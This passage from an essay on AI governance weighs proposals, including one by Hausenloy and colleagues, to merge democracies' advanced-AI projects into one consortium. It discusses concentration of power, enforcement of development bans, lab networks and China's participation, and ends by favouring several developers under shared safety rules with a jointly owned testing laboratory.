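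A reader of the essay objected that a joint project among democracies could leave the world with a single point of failure. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so one movement could win elections in several member countries and take over the project through its own rules. The 0.2% calculation misses this risk because it assumes that each leader's risk is independent of the others'. If there were several independent projects, the rest could survive the corruption of one, provided that it was not already far ahead.

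The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would concentrate power the most. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same consortium as part of a wider plan, and would also have it prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. One body would then build the technology and suppress its competitors, an even worse combination of duties than the one that compromised the US Atomic Energy Commission. A separate agency could enforce the ban instead. Exempting the consortium from the ban is also odd, because the ban exists because nobody knows how to build such AI safely, and joint ownership does not change that. The promise to stop when safety cannot be proved resolves this problem only if the consortium's directors are willing to spend years producing nothing their governments can use.

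Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single site could slow safety research, which benefits from different groups trying different approaches. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. This would preserve some variety, but laboratories under one treaty organisation would still answer to the same governments.

The case for merging national AI projects is strongest if China takes part, because the members could then stop development without leaving their main competitor to continue. Such a merger is also the least likely, and the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other of accidents. A merger among US allies would be easier to arrange, but it would remove competitors who might expose one another's abuses, while China continued development outside it. For now, the allies would do better to keep several developers,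 hold them all to the same safety rules and jointly own something smaller, such as a laboratory that tests other people's models. If that worked, they could invite China to join without showing it how to build anything.
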